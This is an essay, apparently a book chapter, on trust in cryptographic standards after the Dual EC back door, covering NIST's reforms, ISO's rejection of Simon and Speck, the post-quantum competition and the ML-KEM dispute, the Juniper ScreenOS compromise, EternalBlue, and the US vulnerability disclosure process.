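Wertheimer did not say how the NSA had chosen *P* and *Q* or whether anyone had kept *d*. In the same article he discussed how the Taliban communicated, and *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* asked why he could write about that but not about two constants in a withdrawn standard. Even a plain denial would have settled little, because nobody can prove that they have destroyed a number. The NSA could have provided proof in 2004 by generating *Q* with a public method, but it would not let Johnson discuss the one he knew of.

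## NIST's repair of its standards process, and the standards others refused

The NSA never explained where the constants in Dual EC came from, so NIST had to repair its standards without knowing their origin. By 10 September 2013, five days after the encryption stories appeared, NIST had advised against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for public comment. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from the draft revision, told users to move to one of the other three generators and listed the certified products that contained Dual EC. It said that some of these products used a different generator by default, and that users might be able to reconfigure the rest. NIST published the final version, without Dual EC, in June 2015.

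### The outside review of 2014

NIST also had to find out why it had accepted the algorithm. Seven experts examined this for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, including Felten, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, and Ellen Richey, who was in charge of risk at Visa. Each wrote a separate report because federal law on advisory committees barred a joint one.

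The reviewers found that NIST had depended on the NSA for more than advice. NIST had no expert in elliptic curves on its staff when it adopted Dual EC, and its few cryptographers spent their limited time on the generators they understood. Some of the NSA's comments on draft standards were not on the public record. A 1989 memorandum between the two agencies also required a joint working group to review NIST's security techniques for consistency with national security before publication. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and NIST could not act until it was resolved. Felten thought that if this amounted to an NSA veto, it was inappropriate and possibly illegal. A 2010 version dropped the dispute procedure but kept the review.

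The experts agreed that NIST needed more cryptographers of its own but disagreed about how it should deal with the NSA. Preneel thought the law should ideally stop requiring NIST to coordinate with the agency. Steve Lipner of Microsoft wanted NIST to keep seeking the NSA's advice and to take serious conflicts to the White House. Richey opposed appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's mission. Her objection is a good one, because the White House also wants intelligence and might accept a weaker standard to get it. She suggested excluding participants with a conflict of interest from final decisions about their own contributions.

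For their review, the experts held only two conference calls and a one-day meeting, and they had not studied the original emails when they wrote their reports. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he could not tell whether it had been complicit or whether the NSA had pressured its staff. Felten was more confident that NIST had acted in good faith.

In July 2014 the committee recommended that NIST hire more experts, hold open competitions where appropriate, and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. It also told NIST's managers to seek changes to the legal requirement to consult the NSA if that requirement hindered their independence. Alan Grayson, a member of Congress, had proposed removing the requirement, but it stayed in the law.

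NIST told the experts that it would now acknowledge every NSA contribution to a standard in the standard itself. Outsiders might have examined Dual EC sooner had they known that the NSA had supplied it. NIST also published its memorandum with the NSA. NIST says it took public comments on its written principles in 2014 and 2015 and incorporated the committee's recommendations in the final version of March 2016.

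The first draft of the principles had listed transparency, openness, technical merit, balance, integrity and continuous improvement. Richey worried about "balance", because readers could take it to mean that NIST would weigh the government's other interests against security. The principles also bound only NIST, not the NSA.

### Constants with nothing up the sleeve

A standard can protect its users from a dishonest designer without relying on anyone's principles. Cryptographers call a constant a "nothing up my sleeve" number if its designer uses a public procedure to derive it from something innocent, such as the digits of π. The NSA had rejected this kind of procedure for Dual EC. Felten thought NIST could have held a public ceremony to generate new points this way.

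But a designer who follows a public procedure may still be able to influence the outcome. NIST's standard for digital signatures recommends 15 elliptic curves, which the NSA generated in the 1990s. For many of them, the NSA fed a number called a seed into a hash function and derived the curve from the result. NIST has checked that the seeds produce the curves, but it could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried.

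If the NSA secretly knew how to break a fraction *p* of the curves that everyone else believed to be strong, it would have to try about 1/*p* seeds, on average, to find a weak curve. If one curve in a million were weak, about a million tries would be enough, and the published calculation would look the same as if the seed had been chosen honestly.

Using famous constants as seeds reduces this problem but does not remove it. A designer who can choose among ten constants, ten hash functions, ten ways of writing the constant in binary and ten ways of turning the result into a curve has 10,000 curves to pick from, and can give a plausible reason for each. In 2014 Bernstein, Lange and others demonstrated this by deriving a curve from the cosine of 1 so that one of its coefficients contained the characters BADA55.

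There is no evidence that the NSA did this with NIST's curves. Preneel reported that most experts did not believe the curves had a back door, and NIST's staff said researchers knew of no class of weak curves large enough to make the search practical. The suspected weakness would also differ from the one in Dual EC, which depended on a secret number that only the designer held. A weakness in the curves would depend on a mathematical discovery that a Russian or Chinese researcher could also make.

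Users who distrusted government-chosen curves could also use Curve25519, which was chosen outside government and published by Bernstein in 2006. Its equation is *y² = x³ + 486662x² + x* modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Bernstein picked 486662 because it was the smallest coefficient that met his published requirements for security and speed, which left him very little freedom to hide a weakness in the curve. Key exchange with this curve, called X25519, became the usual method on the web, and NIST added the curve to its own recommendations in 2023.

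### The ciphers that ISO refused

Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers from the NSA, raised the same doubts about an entire design. These block ciphers use a secret key to scramble data in fixed-size blocks, and are simple enough to run on very small devices such as sensors and the radio tags that shops attach to goods. The NSA began work on them in 2011 and published them in the summer of 2013. In autumn 2014, the American delegation proposed them for an ISO standard on lightweight cryptography, which already included the block ciphers PRESENT and CLEFIA.

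The NSA had published the ciphers without a security analysis or an explanation of its design choices. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* said that best practice requires anyone proposing a new cipher to provide both. A designer who has tried hard to break a cipher can tell others which attacks to expect and why the number of scrambling rounds is enough. Without that information, outsiders have to start their analysis from scratch. The NSA released what it called a design rationale in 2017, after strong opposition in ISO. *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018) objected that it left many questions open and that the agency had constantly refused to give details.

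The smallest versions had a plainer defect, which was that their blocks were too short. If a cipher uses blocks of *n* bits, repeated blocks become likely after about 2^(*n*/2) of them, and the repetitions begin to reveal information about the messages. With 32-bit blocks, this happens after about 65,000 blocks, or a quarter of a megabyte. With 128-bit blocks, it takes about 300 million terabytes.

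The NSA told the committee that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit the ciphers. It wanted an international standard so that the Defense Department could buy secure equipment on the commercial market. It had certified the largest versions for systems that handle American secrets. No outsider had broken a full version of either cipher, although published attacks had reached about 70 per cent of the rounds in some versions.

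The certification deserves more weight than critics of the NSA might give it. The Defense Department had also used Dual EC, but the NSA could in principle have protected its own side then, because an attacker needed the secret number. Nobody knows how to hide a comparable secret in a cipher as simple as Speck. If the NSA knew a weakness in the largest versions, it would be risking American secrets in the hope that no rival found it.

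By September 2017 the NSA had agreed to drop the smaller versions of its Simon and Speck ciphers, but experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, continued to resist. The ISO committee rejected both cipher families in April 2018, after three and a half years of discussion. Ashur and Luykx's slides, *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, begin with Dual EC, which ISO had standardized in 2005.

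Distrust clearly affected the result, since delegates rejected ciphers that nobody had broken. But they were asking the NSA for the kind of analysis that other designers routinely provide. Before 2013 the agency could perhaps have relied on its reputation instead.

Despite the refusal, ISO published in November 2018 standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different ISO committee handled these standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed the one for Simon in April 2024.

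### How the post-quantum competition ran

An open competition makes the designers' motives less important, because rivals have a strong incentive to look for weaknesses. NIST had already used this method to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, a Belgian design, and its newest hash function. It used the method again for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography by solving the discrete logarithm problem, and an agency could record messages today and decrypt them once it has such a machine.

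NIST called for designs in December 2016 and accepted 69 of them as complete a year later. Teams from many countries published their designs and reasoning, and anyone could publish an attack. NIST reduced the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020. It chose four winners in July 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

Public attacks eliminated designs that had looked strong for years. In February 2022 Ward Beullens broke a version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, weeks after NIST selected it for further study. These breaks show that the candidates were seriously tested, but also that several years of testing may not be enough.

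The standard for agreeing on keys is ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber. Its public key contains a list of numbers *t = As + e*, where *A* is a public table of numbers, *s* is a secret list of small numbers and *e* is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* by the methods for simultaneous equations taught at school. With them, finding *s* is a lattice problem, and the security of ML-KEM depends on nobody having a fast way to solve it. The designers avoided the trouble with constants by having every user generate a fresh *A* from a random 32-byte seed, which is part of the public key, so no agency could have prepared a special *A* in advance.

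The NSA did not enter a design in NIST's post-quantum competition. Its mathematicians tried to break the candidates and advised NIST, and Rob Joyce, its head of cybersecurity, said in May 2022 that there were no back doors. Outsiders could see the designs and the published attacks, but not everything the NSA had told NIST. In August 2022 Bernstein announced on his blog that he was suing the government for records about the NSA, NIST and the post-quantum project. He later disputed NIST's calculation of the security of the smallest version of Kyber. He had worked on several entries, including a rival to Kyber, so he had both expert knowledge and a stake in the outcome.

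Cryptographers still disagree about how much reassurance NIST's open process provides. In the email discussion *NSA up to their old tricks*, Salz (2025) replied to a comparison with Dual EC by saying he had not heard anyone deny that NIST ran an open global competition. Farrell (2025) answered that he had been amazed that so many academic cryptographers accepted a NIST competition so soon after Dual EC. Salz is right that the two cases differ, because the NSA wrote Dual EC and academics wrote Kyber. But NIST still had to choose among designs that nobody had broken, and private advice could have influenced that choice.

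NIST also altered the winner. To agree on a key, one computer picks 32 random bytes and encrypts them with the other's public key, and the other recovers them. The original design hashed the random bytes first, in case they came from a bad generator. NIST removed this step because its rules already require an approved generator. Without it, an eavesdropper still would not see the generator's output, but a malicious computer at the other end of the connection would. NIST had once approved Dual EC, and 32 bytes of its output had been enough for Shumow and Ferguson's attack. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) warns programmers of this danger and cites the attacks on Dual EC. The change does no harm as long as the generator is sound, but it makes users rely on NIST's approval of generators, which had failed them before.

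### One lock or two

In 2025 the dispute moved to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS. Engineers there agreed that TLS needed ML-KEM but disagreed about whether to publish a specification for using it alone.

Most browsers use a hybrid, in which the two computers run X25519 and ML-KEM side by side and derive their key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. If a quantum computer breaks X25519, the connection is still as safe as ML-KEM, and if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM, X25519 still protects the connection from attackers without a quantum computer. In the common version, ML-KEM sends 1,184 bytes in one direction and 1,088 in the other, and X25519 adds only 32 bytes each way, less than three per cent. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved three hybrids, two of which use curves that the NSA generated, as a proposed standard. The specification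 came out in August 2026.

Deirdre Connolly wrote the separate specification for standalone ML-KEM. Bernstein, in cr.yp.to (2025), accused the NSA of buying support for it. He pointed to the NSA budget, revealed by Snowden, for influencing commercial standards, and quoted an NSA statement that the agency was looking for products supporting standalone ML-KEM. Cisco had explained its support by saying this was what its customer was "willing to buy". When the working group's chairs asked for final objections in November 2025, employees of the NSA, GCHQ and the Canadian signals agency supported publication, as did a NIST employee who said he was not speaking for NIST. Bernstein argued that the IETF had no rule to stop interested parties from dominating a decision.

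Bernstein also disputed how the chairs had counted. By his tally, 20 people had supported taking up the document in April 2025, two had supported it conditionally and seven had opposed it, which he considered a majority but not a consensus. The IETF decides by "rough consensus", which the chairs judge without a formal vote. The responsible area director upheld the decision on review, as he explained in a message to the IETF list on 1 November 2025. The Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals, denied Bernstein's appeal of April 2026. In a clarification quoted on the Cryptography mailing list, the board said it had not found that the chairs had exceeded their discretion.

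Supporters of the standalone option replied that a specification is not a recommendation. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, called ML-KEM alone worse than the hybrid by every measure. Dukhovni (2026) answered that the document would only give a stable description of how to use standalone ML-KEM to people who had already chosen it. Connolly's document is informational, and the official registry will mark the option "N", meaning that the IETF has not evaluated it and makes no statement about its suitability. The document's earlier rationale was that some users want or need post-quantum security without a hybrid, and that everyone will eventually need a way to move beyond hybrids. If quantum computers can break X25519, including it in a hybrid will add code to maintain without protecting against anyone who has such a computer. A former NIST lattice cryptographer,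 posting as dapon.crypto, also asked the group to publish.

Both sides cite a mathematical analysis by Nadim Kobeissi. Connolly uses it to show that TLS keeps its security if ML-KEM is sound. Lee cites its conclusion that a hybrid neutralizes the weaknesses of using ML-KEM alone. Both can be right, because they disagree about what happens if ML-KEM is not sound.

Bernstein's evidence establishes that the NSA used its buying power to create demand for the standalone option, but not that the NSA can break ML-KEM. He acknowledges that an attacker might publicly pay for something it secretly knows to be right. The agency wants ML-KEM for American national security systems, so a secret weakness would put those systems at risk, though Bernstein maintains that the agency quietly uses stronger protection for the data it cares about. His engineering argument doesn't depend on the accusation. Two of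 NIST's candidates were broken within months of each other in 2022, and 64 bytes is a small addition to protect against a third failure.

The comparison with Dual EC is strongest on purchasing. With Dual EC, as with standalone ML-KEM, government requirements gave companies a reason to include an option that few others wanted. RSA then made Dual EC the default for everybody, and an "N" in a registry would not stop a company from doing the same with standalone ML-KEM. But that choice would be visible, because the two computers announce their method at the start of each connection, and ML-KEM has no known secret number that would let one agency in.

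The agencies met resistance. The November 2025 call ended without consensus to publish the document as it stood, according to the IETF's *WG Last Call* thread, and the group revised it. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) counts three such calls in the working group before the wider IETF began its own in July 2026. By October the steering group had approved the document and it was waiting for an editor.

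### Trust restored, or less trust needed?

The experts of 2014 hoped to restore confidence in NIST, and that confidence has largely returned. Felten wrote that cryptographers believed NIST had not wanted a back door and were willing to be convinced over time. Researchers around the world then spent years on NIST's competition, and companies quickly adopted the result. Antipov's *ML-KEM* cites Cloudflare's figure that up to two-thirds of human traffic on its network uses the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM.

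The same figure shows how users have protected themselves in case NIST is wrong. They combine its new algorithm with an older one, designed by one of its fiercest critics, so that an attacker would have to break both. Much of this caution is about the new mathematics and would make sense even if the NSA did not exist. Still, this hybrid has lasted, as have public constants and tables that each user generates afresh, because these measures work even for people who doubt NIST's competence or the NSA's honesty.

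Trust in the NSA did not recover to the same degree. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, December 2026) still described it as "a generally mistrusted agency" that many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor. The ISO delegates had required it to explain its designs, and the IETF's critics treated its support for a specification as a reason for suspicion, even when academics had designed the algorithm.

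Public scrutiny takes time, however. The post-quantum competition took almost eight years to produce its first standards. Rivest warned in 2014 that NIST should prepare for failures much more serious than Dual EC and have a tested alternative ready for every important algorithm. NIST partly followed this advice in March 2025, when it chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. But when someone finds a serious weakness and keeps the details secret, users must rely on the word of those who know and decide what to do before outsiders can check anything. NIST's only public statement about the weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 named no algorithms.

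## Weaknesses kept secret and then used by others: Juniper, EternalBlue and the disclosure process

An agency that keeps a weakness secret leaves everyone who uses the product exposed, including its own country's hospitals and banks. Intelligence officials justify this with an assumption they call NOBUS ("nobody but us"), which holds that an agency can safely keep a weakness if nobody else can exploit it. It failed in two well-documented cases. In 2012 an intruder took over a copy of Dual EC inside firewalls made by Juniper Networks, and in 2017 North Korean and Russian hackers used a Windows attack that the NSA had developed and lost.

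### What keeps others out

Only someone who knows the secret number *d* can use the back door in Dual EC. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) defines control as how far the person who planted a weakness can limit who exploits it once it is public. The paper rates Dual EC high on control and ordinary programming mistakes low, because anyone who learns of a mistake can use it.

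An agency that finds a mistake in someone else's software therefore has much less reason to assume that nobody else can exploit it. It has to hope that rivals lack the skill or luck to find the same mistake, and that its own staff and computers do not leak it.

### Juniper's second generator

Companies and governments used Juniper's NetScreen firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic between offices over the public internet. Customers included telecommunications companies and US military agencies, according to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021). In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to version 6.2 of ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system. It kept the standard's *P* but replaced the NSA's *Q* with its own point. Juniper has never explained how it generated that point, so outsiders cannot tell whether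 anyone knew the matching *d*.

Juniper also seemed to have a second safeguard. It said in October 2013 that ScreenOS used Dual EC only to supply input to an older generator, ANSI X9.31, whose output was used for encryption. If so, an eavesdropper would never see the Dual EC output needed for the attack.

In fact the older generator, X9.31, never ran. To produce 32 random bytes, ScreenOS should have called X9.31 four times, for eight bytes each time, using a counter to track how many bytes were done. But it first called a routine that used Dual EC to make new starting values for X9.31. That routine put 32 bytes of Dual EC output in the memory reserved for the final result and left the counter at 32. Because the counter showed that all 32 bytes were ready, ScreenOS skipped the X9.31 step and passed on the raw Dual EC output.

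Other changes in the same release made this output more useful to an eavesdropper. At the start of a VPN connection, each side sends an unencrypted random number called a nonce. The eavesdropper needs at least 26 bytes of a Dual EC output to recover the generator's state. ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, which would have been too short, but version 6.2 sent 32-byte nonces.

Version 6.2 also generated nonces and secret keys in advance, usually the nonces first. In a simple setup, the generator's first four outputs became nonces and the next two became keys, so the first connection used output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its key. An eavesdropper who knew *d* could recover the state from output 1 and run the generator forward to output 5. If ScreenOS had generated the key first, she could not have run the generator backward to find it and would have needed to record an earlier connection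 as well.

As far as outsiders can tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. Some could have been innocent, since preparing numbers in advance speeds up connections and programmers often misplace a counter. But the researchers who later studied the code knew of no cryptographic reason to prefer a 32-byte nonce to a 20-byte one, and no one can tell from the code alone why so many changes that helped an attacker arrived together.

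### The replaced constant

In 2012 someone with access to Juniper's source code replaced the x-coordinate of *Q*, along with the expected result of a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Juniper unknowingly distributed the new constant in its official updates from that August or September until December 2015. Whoever chose it presumably knew the new *d* and could decrypt VPN traffic. The generator's output still looked random, so no customer could have detected the change by testing a firewall.

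Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS that could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt VPN connections. The company gave few details, but researchers around the world compared its corrected software with the old versions and found that the VPN fix changed only a few constants. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) includes some of the messages that cryptographers exchanged over the next two days, when they had only a hypothesis. One of them, Matt Blaze, credited Juniper with admitting to a back door instead of quietly fixing it.

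The hypothesis was incomplete, because replacing *Q* would have gained the intruder nothing if X9.31 had been protecting the output. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in the routine but missed it until Willem Pinckaers spotted it. The cryptographer David Wong, who followed the discovery on his blog, thought Juniper must already have known that Dual EC was the only generator in use, because the company had announced that the attack worked.

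*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* describes how a team that included Checkoway, Green and Rescorla then examined dozens of ScreenOS versions going back nearly a decade. They bought a Juniper firewall, installed a *Q* for which they knew *d*, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each connection using only its own recorded traffic. Some customers were less exposed, because one older connection method also required the attacker to guess a shared password, and a strong password would have stopped her.

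The accredited laboratory that tested ScreenOS for federal certification had also missed the bug. It approved the product with X9.31 as its generator, although X9.31 never ran.

Juniper's first repair only restored its original *Q*, which left customers exposed to anyone who knew the *d* for that point. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC after the press reported the researchers' results.

### Who was responsible

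In June 2020, Senators Ron Wyden, Mike Lee and Cory Booker and 13 members of the House asked Juniper how the Dual EC algorithm had got into its products, according to Wyden's office. Juniper replied that it had added Dual EC "at the request of a customer", which it refused to name, CyberScoop reported. Juniper also told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had converted the mechanism first created by the NSA, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020).

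In a Bloomberg investigation, reposted to the BreachExchange mailing list in 2021, former employees said that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC, and that Juniper had added it to satisfy a large customer despite some engineers' concerns. According to two people involved in Juniper's own inquiry and an internal document, APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, made the 2012 change.

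The attribution to China is plausible but rests on anonymous sources and a document the public has not seen. The accounts also conflict on when someone added a secret administrator password to ScreenOS as a separate way in. Bloomberg reported that the hackers returned to add another back door in 2014, but Checkoway's team found the password in a release they dated to April 2013. Nobody outside Juniper and the government knows whose traffic the intruders read, or whether the NSA could read it before 2012.

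The NSA may not know all the answers either. It told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about Juniper and other incidents, but later said it could not find it. Former intelligence officials told Reuters that the agency had changed its practice. According to a passage quoted in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (Schneier, 2020), the agency must now weigh the possible damage before seeking a back door and arrange some kind of warning in case an adversary takes it over.

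Because Juniper had already installed Dual EC, the intruder needed to replace only a constant and its test value to be able to eavesdrop. Building that ability from nothing would have required large changes to the code. A defender of NOBUS could point out that nobody is known to have worked out the original *d*, and that an intruder who can rewrite a company's source code could have planted another kind of back door. The secret password shows that this was possible, and it also went unnoticed for a long time. But an intruder who uses a password has to connect to the firewall, whereas one who holds *d* can listen from elsewhere on the network without connecting to it.

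### EternalBlue and the Shadow Brokers

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for a program that exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing. An attacker could take control of a vulnerable computer by sending it a specially made message. Nobody had to open a file or click a link, so one infected machine could automatically attack the next. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the program for more than five years and that former employees described the intelligence it produced as exceptional.

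In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The first release included attacks on firewalls made by Cisco, Fortinet and Juniper. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it obtained the tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, according to the Washington Post. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

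On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, encrypting people's files and demanding payment to restore them. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals and other services. The National Audit Office estimated that the trusts cancelled 19,000 appointments and operations, and the health department later put the total cost at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

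NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread through their networks using stolen passwords and two leaked NSA tools, one of which was EternalBlue. It demanded a ransom but was designed to destroy data. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russia's military.

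The NSA's silence was only one cause of this damage. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, but many victims had not installed it or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. NotPetya could also infect patched machines if it had captured an administrator's password. But many of the computers that were vulnerable in 2017 would probably have been patched if the NSA had reported the flaw several years earlier. The agency gave its warning only after it had lost control of the tool, which left owners weeks rather than years to act.

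### Heartbleed and the origin of the disclosure process

The US government had a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the competing interests of agencies that want to use a flaw and those that want it repaired. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the process grew out of working groups in 2008 and 2009, which placed its secretariat in the NSA's defensive branch. The government adopted a written charter in 2010 but kept it secret, and agencies did not follow it for three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that only the NSA reviewed flaws during this time, and did so internally (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

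The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that researchers announced in April 2014. An attacker could send a web server a short message, overstate its length and request it back. The server did not check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had used it.

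The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied Bloomberg's report. The office said that the government would have disclosed so serious a flaw and revealed that it had a process "biased toward responsibly disclosing" vulnerabilities. The officials offered this process as reassurance, but their own agencies had ignored it until shortly before. Nobody has published evidence confirming Bloomberg's report. The faulty code was only about two years old, so the NSA would have had to find it almost at once for the report to be true.

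The first Shadow Brokers release raised the question again. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argued that the leaked firewall attacks disproved the government's claim that it kept flaws secret only in narrow circumstances. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a study published by Columbia University, concluded more cautiously that the NSA had probably not directly broken White House policy. The Cisco flaw affected widely used equipment, which should have favoured disclosure under that policy, but the policy had very large exceptions.

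Critics may also have overestimated how many flaws the NSA kept secret. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia, asked an audience of hackers that month how many zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, the agency was keeping. Most guessed hundreds. Healey estimated dozens, based on interviews, public documents and budgets (Fortune, 2016). His estimate makes "hoarding" a less apt description, although a single Windows flaw was enough for WannaCry.

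### The 2017 charter

The leaks added to demands for more openness, and the Trump administration published a revised charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the decision to tools that the government had lost and hackers then used in worldwide attacks, while Dark Reading (2017) linked it to the outcry over the Shadow Brokers.

The agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat, which the NSA still runs, notifies the other agencies, and they have five business days to respond. If they cannot agree, a review board votes. Its members include the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the NSA, and Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. No company or independent representative of the public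 has a vote.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do and whether the maker can repair it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. It also considers the effect on American companies and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency normally has seven business days to tell the maker. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year, or sooner if the government learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw.

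Agencies need not submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a confidentiality agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms, though they must report it to the board's chair. The exception for purchases is hard to justify on security grounds. According to Zetter, a seller asks for confidentiality when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the agency has particular reason to expect that someone else will have it.

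The board also has to estimate risks that software makers cannot measure well. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft had trouble knowing how many other companies had built a piece of its code into medical devices or banking machines.

### What the published figures reveal

Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews, but for years they published no numbers to support this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the first such numbers. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the 39 the makers then fixed.

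The document does not give the number of flaws kept. If the 90 per cent rate applied to that year's new cases, 29 disclosures would mean the board kept about three. That is consistent with a small stockpile, but it is a rough guess that leaves out everything exempt from review. A percentage also counts a minor bug the same as a flaw like EternalBlue.

Congress required annual public figures going back to 2018, but when Zetter wrote, only those for 2023 had appeared. An aide to Wyden told her that the public still could not learn how often agencies that conduct attacks outvoted those responsible for defence. The reporting requirement is the only part of the process set in law. Healey warned that a president who wanted more hacking could reverse the presumption, so that agencies kept flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them.

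### How often two parties find the same flaw

If rivals rarely find the same flaws, an agency that keeps one secret adds little risk to the public as long as it prevents leaks. Two studies published in 2017 give different estimates of how often others find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 attack programs from a private group and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year. The flaws lasted almost seven years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and OpenSSL and found that at least two parties independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year.

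The difference matters more the longer an agency waits. If a flaw has a constant yearly chance *r* of rediscovery, the chance that somebody else finds it within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Over five years, roughly the time the NSA is said to have used EternalBlue, this gives:

| Yearly rate | Chance of rediscovery within five years |
|---|---|
| 5.7 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 56 per cent |
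| 20 per cent | 67 per cent |

The two higher figures may be overestimates, because duplicate reports tend to arrive soon after the first discovery, when many researchers are searching the same code with the same tools.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies counted different kinds of flaws. RAND studied flaws held by specialists who wanted to keep them secret and had reason to prefer obscure ones. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws that people had reported for repair, often in popular software where companies pay for discoveries. A government's collection is probably closer to RAND's. But neither study could count the cases that matter most for NOBUS, in which a foreign agency finds a flaw and keeps it secret. The US government could have added to the evidence by explaining why it changed its mind about ten flaws in 2023, since it may have caught others using some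 of them.

Both estimates also predate AI systems that can search for flaws on their own. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that monthly reports of serious vulnerabilities rose far above their previous record after Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. These figures don't show how often different people found the same flaw. Still, if several countries run similar models on the same code, they are likely to find many of the same mistakes. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the government must change its process for keeping flaws secret because AI will uncover so many.

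### The case for keeping some flaws

Some defenders of secrecy think the government already discloses too much. Lawfare's *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* argues that the government has many strategic reasons to keep a flaw secret and only a few to disclose it. On this view, any process for deciding which flaws to disclose puts the country at a disadvantage by exposing its most sensitive operations to foreign adversaries. For example, a rival that studies a repaired flaw may find traces of past American spying on its computers. Disclosure by the United States also does not oblige Russia or China to disclose the flaws they hold.

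Defenders can also argue that hacking particular targets is less intrusive than weakening standards or collecting records in bulk. A flaw in Windows exists whether or not the NSA finds it, and the agency can use it against a chosen computer. Each use risks discovery, which gives the agency a reason to be selective. In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau similarly argued that police investigators should use existing flaws instead of requiring companies to build in new ones.

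This is a good argument for hacking but a weaker one for keeping flaws secret for long. An attack may target one person, but the unrepaired flaw leaves every user exposed, much as a weakened standard does. Bellovin and his colleagues therefore wanted the police to report flaws as soon as they found them. Investigators could still use a flaw until the maker had repaired it and users had installed the repair. An intelligence agency that wants to watch a careful foreign government for years would lose more under this rule than a police force would, so the argument for the rule does not settle whether the NSA should follow it.

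### Attacks on the mathematics

In December 2026, after AI companies privately told the government about weaknesses in some deployed encryption, Soghoian argued that the disclosure process favours secrecy and probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. His first claim is hard to reconcile with a disclosure rate of 90 per cent, unless the few flaws that agencies keep, or those they never submit to the process, are the most dangerous, which the published figures cannot rule out.

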